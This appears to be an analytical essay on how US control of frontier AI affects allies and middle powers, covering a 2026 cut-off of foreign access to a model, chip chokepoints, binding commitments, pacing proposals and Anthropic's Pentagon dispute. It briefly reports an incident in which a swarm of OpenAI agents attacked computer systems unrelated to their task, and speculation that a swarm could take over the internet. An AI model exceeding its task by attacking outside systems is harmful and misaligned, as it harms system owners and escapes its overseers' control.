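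Chinese open-weight models are harder to take away than anything else in the table, so a ministry that had built its services on one would have seen no disruption on 12 June. Some governments already prefer these models, according to Chatham House.

Chinese developers are behind, and a company that is behind can attract users by giving away what the leader sells, so their free models don't show that China is the more generous power. Publishing a model as good at hacking as Mythos would also be dangerous. Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months of June 2026. If one of them published the weights, every country would have the means to defend itself and to attack.

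### How middle powers could respond

The EU's commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, called the cut-off "another wake-up call" for Europe. The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, saw it in *Dependence Day?* (2026) as a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal. Kerry compares it with the 2013 leaks about American surveillance. President Obama reassured Americans that one of the programmes did not apply to them, which alarmed people in other countries, and European distrust outlasted the reforms that followed. By 2026, 46 countries were publicly funding about 135 projects to build their own AI.

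Whether that money is well spent depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes four scenarios. They combine fast or slow improvement in the best models with a large or small "frontier premium", meaning how much better those models are than open or cheap ones.

Fast progress with a large premium produces what the Carnegie researchers call Chokepoint World. A few companies have systems that nobody else can copy, and the United States has the means and motive to ration them. Its allies may lobby for privileged access, but the public everywhere gets weaker models.

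Of the other three scenarios, Tiered Access seems to fit slow progress with a large premium, where the leader can still ration its models but other countries have longer to adjust. Transform or Die suggests fast progress with a small premium. Almost everyone could then get powerful AI, and the danger would be failing to reorganise an economy quickly enough to use it. Adopt for Advantage implies slow progress with a small premium, in which case a country might do best to concentrate on using cheap models rather than building its own.

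The June order would have mattered little if the premium had been small, because users could have switched to an open model with little loss of quality. American models appear to have pulled further ahead since then, which moves the world closer to Chokepoint World.

A national model is poor insurance for a single country. Suppose a government expects to lose access in one year out of ten, and its own model would save it 50 units of money in such a year. The model is then worth an average of 5 units a year. If keeping it up to date costs 20 units a year, the government is better off without it. Five similar countries could share that cost at 4 units each, less than the model is worth to each of them, because they can all run copies of it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues more generally that middle powers can keep some freedom of choice if they act together. Each country would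 need its own copy of the weights to avoid depending on another foreign government.

### Leverage from the chip supply chain

Winter-Levy and colleagues think that controlling a chokepoint in the supply chain is valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable in the ones that threaten middle powers most. Several countries control one. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the German company Zeiss makes their mirrors. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea produce most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals, and Taiwan makes the chips themselves.

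Such leverage works slowly. Washington can end access to a model within hours, but if the Netherlands stopped shipping chipmaking machines, American data centres would keep running on the chips they had, and the shortage would come months or years later. A threat to stop servicing machines already in use would work faster.

Washington can also retaliate. ASML gets the light source for its best machines from a subsidiary in San Diego, so the United States could stop their production. Taiwan and South Korea depend on American protection, so threatening the American economy is risky for either of them. Countries that control no chokepoint, including most of Africa and Latin America, have no comparable threat to make.

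A state can lose a chokepoint by using it. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan restricted exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. South Korean companies found other suppliers and made more at home, their factories kept running, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. A chokepoint probably gives a state the most leverage when others know about it but it has not yet been used. The same is true of American control over models, and the June order has already given other countries a reason to look for alternatives, as financial sanctions did with the dollar.

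### What a benevolent government would have done

A benevolent government might also have issued the June order if it believed that Chinese spies were about to get a powerful hacking tool, so how much the order should change anyone's mind depends on how serious the threat was. An observer might start out thinking the American government equally likely to be benevolent or self-serving, and give a self-serving one a 60 per cent chance of issuing such an order. If the threat was serious enough that a benevolent government had a 50 per cent chance of doing the same, the observer should still put the probability of benevolence at about 45 per cent. If the threat was so minor that the chance was only 10 per cent, the probability of benevolence falls to about 14 per cent. Outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth without the government's evidence.

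The quick reversal is also weak evidence of the government's motives. Once Anthropic had fixed the problem, a generous government would have restored access, and so would a selfish one that wanted to sell American AI abroad.

The order in which organisations regained access to Mythos 5 is more informative. American organisations came first, and allied cyber defenders were still waiting after the Commerce Department had lifted its controls. This looks like favouring Americans rather than hostility to allies, and officials in a hurry may have started with the organisations they knew. But it is still some evidence against the expectation that a leading democracy will treat its allies' security as its own.

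One case is too few to establish how the United States usually behaves, especially under an administration that even supporters of American primacy consider unusual, but it does show that Washington can cut off foreign access to an American model. Before June 2026, foreign ministries could treat that as a theoretical risk. Now they have to plan for it, even if Washington never issues such an order again. The next serious flaw in a frontier model will provide better evidence of Washington's intentions, because allies will see whether they get a warning before they lose access and whether their defenders regain it at the same time as American ones.

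## Whether a state that leads in AI could bind itself

Allies would have less need to guess at Washington's intentions if the United States could make promises that it could not break without serious harm to itself. Such promises would also partly answer the republican complaint about the kind master. But a promise to share power is credible only while breaking it would harm the state that made it, and a large enough lead in AI could let that state break the promise unharmed. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

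### Why a promise may not outlast the lead

Suppose a leading state needs its partners' chipmaking machines, memory chips and customers. With their help, its AI will produce output worth 100 in a second period, and without it only 50. To win their help in the first period, the state promises them 40 of the 100, which would leave it with 60. If the partners can still withhold things worth 50 to the state in the second period, breaking the promise would leave it with only 50, so it keeps its promise. But if the state has meanwhile used AI to learn to make its own machines, the partners may be able to withhold only 10, and it would then get 90 by breaking the promise.

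Partners who expect this will refuse to help in the first period. The leader then ends up with 50 instead of 60, and the partners get nothing instead of 40. The leader would therefore gain from binding itself, but it has to do so while it still needs something from them.

A state also becomes less willing to bind itself as its lead grows. Suppose a government values leading alone at 100, a binding agreement to share power at 70, and domination by its rival at zero. It should prefer the agreement only while its chance of winning the race is below 70 per cent, so it might sign at 60 per cent but refuse once a larger lead had raised its chance to 90.

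Ikenberry's strategic restraint depends on institutions becoming harder to leave over time, as he expected they would, but a leader in AI may need its partners less each year. Even if the government that makes a promise intends to keep it, a different government may be in office when the time comes.

### A joint project like Intelsat

The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed that countries develop artificial general intelligence together. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, he argues that most of the gains would come from giving the project a monopoly on developing the technology, in law or in practice, and from making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. Other countries would have real influence over a small number of decisions, while the United States would run the project from day to day. Forethought, which describes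 the proposal as work in progress, thinks this division would make the project more feasible and less bureaucratic.

MacAskill's model is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite system. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), he and Rose Hadshar prefer it to the usual comparisons with the Manhattan Project and the European physics laboratory CERN, because people will probably use AI mainly for commerce.

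Intelsat shows that a country far ahead in a technology can give up some control over it. When it began in 1964, the American company Comsat held 61 per cent of the shares and managed the system. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 limited each member to 40 per cent of the votes, and Comsat had handed over the management by the end of the decade.

But the United States needed the other members. A satellite call needs a ground station at each end, so a global network would have been useless without foreign partners, whereas an AI model in a Texas data centre can run without them. The United States also used its lead in rockets to protect Intelsat from competition. In the 1970s it agreed to launch the Franco-German Symphonie satellites only if their owners did not run them as a commercial service, which helped persuade Europeans to build their own rocket.

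It is hard to see who would enforce the foreign members' votes once the joint project had succeeded. Americans would be running the computers, and a president could order them to ignore a vote. The monopoly would make this worse, because the other members would have agreed not to build a competing system. Members could split the cryptographic key to the model's weights so that no country could run the model alone. That would stop the United States from suddenly seizing the model, but not from training a replacement with the same staff and chips.

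### Computing power on foreign soil

Partners could also ask for a share of the computing power. The location of the chips matters more than who owns them. The Japanese government can take over or switch off a data centre near Osaka, but a Japanese investor with a stake in a Texas data centre has only the rights that American courts and officials allow.

Even that leverage shrinks unless the partners keep adding chips. If the world's computing power doubled every year and the partners stopped building when they had 40 per cent of it, their share would fall to 5 per cent in three years. They would also need an up-to-date model to run on their chips, and American security officials would object that spies could steal the model more easily from a dozen countries than from one.

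Engineers might be able to make chips that stop working unless several governments renew a licence. A leading state could escape this control by making chips that don't need a licence. For now that would be difficult without Taiwan's help, but a decisive lead in AI might make it much easier.

### Treaties without a sheriff

A leading state could sign a treaty to pay other countries a share of its income from AI. Whether it kept paying would depend on what those countries could do if it stopped.

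The American record on international rulings fits this expectation. In November 2003 the World Trade Organization ruled against American tariffs on steel. The European Union prepared to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American exports, and within weeks President Bush lifted the tariffs, saying they had achieved their purpose. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. Nicaragua bought too little from the United States to threaten similar retaliation, and the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

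Persuading a technological leader to sign a treaty can be just as hard. Under the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, companies that mined the deep seabed would have had to share technology and revenue with poorer countries. The Reagan administration refused to sign. Other governments dropped the requirement to share technology in 1994, but the United States still hasn't ratified the convention.

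Payment in advance would be more dependable. If poorer countries received shares in AI companies today, a future American government could still confiscate them, but that would be harder than failing to pay, because it would have to seize property openly and would frighten other investors.

### Limits agreed with China

If the United States and China agreed to limit their most advanced AI and the United States cheated, China could punish the breach by going back to racing. No other state could respond this way, and the threat works only while China is close enough behind for its return to the race to matter.

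Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He wants more coordination on safety while the United States keeps its export controls in place. These controls are meant to widen the American lead, and a wide enough lead would leave China unable to enforce any agreement it had negotiated, though he could argue that the controls also give China a reason to negotiate.

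In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union, near equals in nuclear weapons, signed a treaty that limited their defences against each other's missiles. The United States withdrew in 2002, when Russia was far weaker and could do little except object. But the United States had kept to the treaty for more than a decade after the Soviet collapse, so a commitment may survive for some time after the other side loses the power to enforce it.

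Verification would be harder than it was for missiles. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but they can't see a better training method. They would also have to discover cheating before it produced a decisive lead. If cheating could produce that lead in four months and inspectors needed six to discover it, the agreement would not protect the other states.

### Pacing the frontier

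Domestic law may have an advantage over all these arrangements because the people who enforce it live inside the leading state. American judges and legislators would still be there after foreign governments had lost their leverage.

Most current proposals for such laws come from the industry. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for companies to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He thought a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

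He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that democracies coordinate limits on the pace of development, and that they then try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk were among the supporters.

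On 29 September six companies signed an accord at the White House in which they promised to police themselves, with outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. President Trump called it "morally binding", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord is weak because companies that break it face no penalty.

In November, Amodei asked for legislation that would require developers to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and admit evaluators. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. He would also hold back models that became too capable for their safeguards. The government could stop a training run as well as a release, a power that Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares to a licence to train. Amodei still rejects a general pause, because he thinks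 authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. He argued that a large laboratory with one family of models could absorb the fixed costs, but businesses with many small custom models could not. VandeHei and Allen (2026) note in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Congress had passed nothing eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

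Sacks's objection is strong against any rule that covers small models, but much weaker against one that applies only to the few companies at the frontier. In September he gave a different reply, asking why companies needed the government's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). They don't need permission, but a company that slows down alone may lose its place to one that doesn't.

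Anthropic's concessions show how little a company may be willing to do alone. It has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and it promises to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on better ones. Häggström (2026) considers the 14 days absurdly short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He assumes that there might be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely powerful AI. Waiting 14 days each time would add at most 12 weeks, whereas waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei says would greatly reduce the danger.

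Evaluators also need the backing of an authority that can enforce their findings. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that banks listen to supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties.

For other countries, the main drawback of these plans is that they bind American companies, not the American government. A power to stop training runs could protect foreigners from a reckless project, but it could also give a president another way to control what companies build and for whom. Amodei says coordinated pacing need not end the American lead, so he isn't offering to give that up. Pacing would leave more time to negotiate with other states before the lead became decisive, but it would not give them a say in the decisions.

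Congress could limit what the government may do with AI. Americans could then challenge abuses in court. Foreigners living abroad generally have no rights under the US Constitution, so Congress would have to protect them through ordinary law, which a later Congress could repeal.

### When a supplier says no

A company can also limit how its own government uses its AI. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract ruled out using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

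Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on the appeal court's opinion to describe how the dispute grew. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to include "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept that wording. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

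The government had made the designations under two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. In September two of the three judges in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the other, which was made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. They thought the department had ample support for its view that Claude posed a risk the law covered.

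Both rulings can stand because they concern different powers. But Anthropic says they conflict, and in October it asked the full appeal court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

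Many people would say that Anthropic had no business restraining an elected government, because nobody voted for Amodei. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, Eastman (2026) takes the ruling to mean that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

That seems right but incomplete. A general can't plan a campaign around equipment whose maker might object halfway through. Still, a company that states its terms before selling is not governing anyone, and the government can buy elsewhere. Hegseth went further than that and also stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, which other suppliers will have noticed.

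Foreigners may find the argument about mandates less convincing, since they didn't elect the president either. But they should not expect too much from companies. Anthropic was willing to lose a large customer over its ban on surveillance of Americans, but the ban did not mention surveillance of anyone else.

### A model that refuses

Anthropic also tries to train its models to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately. In January 2026 it published a constitution that sets out the character and values it wants Claude to have. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes the passage on power, in which Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Anthropic says Claude should "refuse to assist with actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ...", even if Anthropic itself makes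 the request. It also counts an illegitimate takeover of the world by people using AI, including its own employees, among the most catastrophic outcomes.

If this training worked, it would restore some of the protection that disappears when machines replace soldiers and officials. But while a few of a thousand officers will probably refuse a terrible order, a thousand copies of one model will tend to respond the same way. Nearly all would refuse if the training had succeeded, or obey if someone had changed it.

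The word "illegitimate" also limits how much the constitution could protect other countries. It fits a coup much better than a tariff or an export ban. The June order that cut off foreign users came from an elected government that claimed legal authority to issue it. A model that refused to help carry out such orders would be overruling elected officials on ordinary policy, which would also be alarming.

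Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution for its mainline, general-access models and acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it. The company can also amend it easily, whereas a national constitution restrains a government partly because the government can't rewrite it alone. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks easy amendment is sensible while the document is so new. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, object that constitutional language obscures who has power over the model and who should answer for it. A government that found Claude uncooperative could also turn to another developer.

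### Handing things over early

Votes in a joint project, benefit-sharing treaties and limits agreed with China all depend on what other states can withhold or do in return. They could work well until one country has a decisive lead, but would probably fail soon afterwards. Domestic courts, officials who refuse illegal orders and well-trained AI models could still restrain that country's government then, but they would mostly protect its own citizens.

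A leading state would find it harder to take back what other countries already have than to withhold what it has promised them. It could therefore deliver what it promised in stages, for instance by giving its partners the weights of each new model six months after finishing it. If it stopped, they would keep the last model but not receive the next. This arrangement would be worth less to them if AI were improving faster, because the same six-month delay would leave the partners further behind.

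Sharing model weights in instalments is risky because each extra copy is another that could be stolen, and a model that can find flaws in software is dangerous in the wrong hands. The United States would accept that risk only if it wanted something badly enough in return. It currently needs Dutch machines, German mirrors, Korean memory and Taiwanese factories for its AI chips, but the governments of those places have not yet asked for model weights in exchange.
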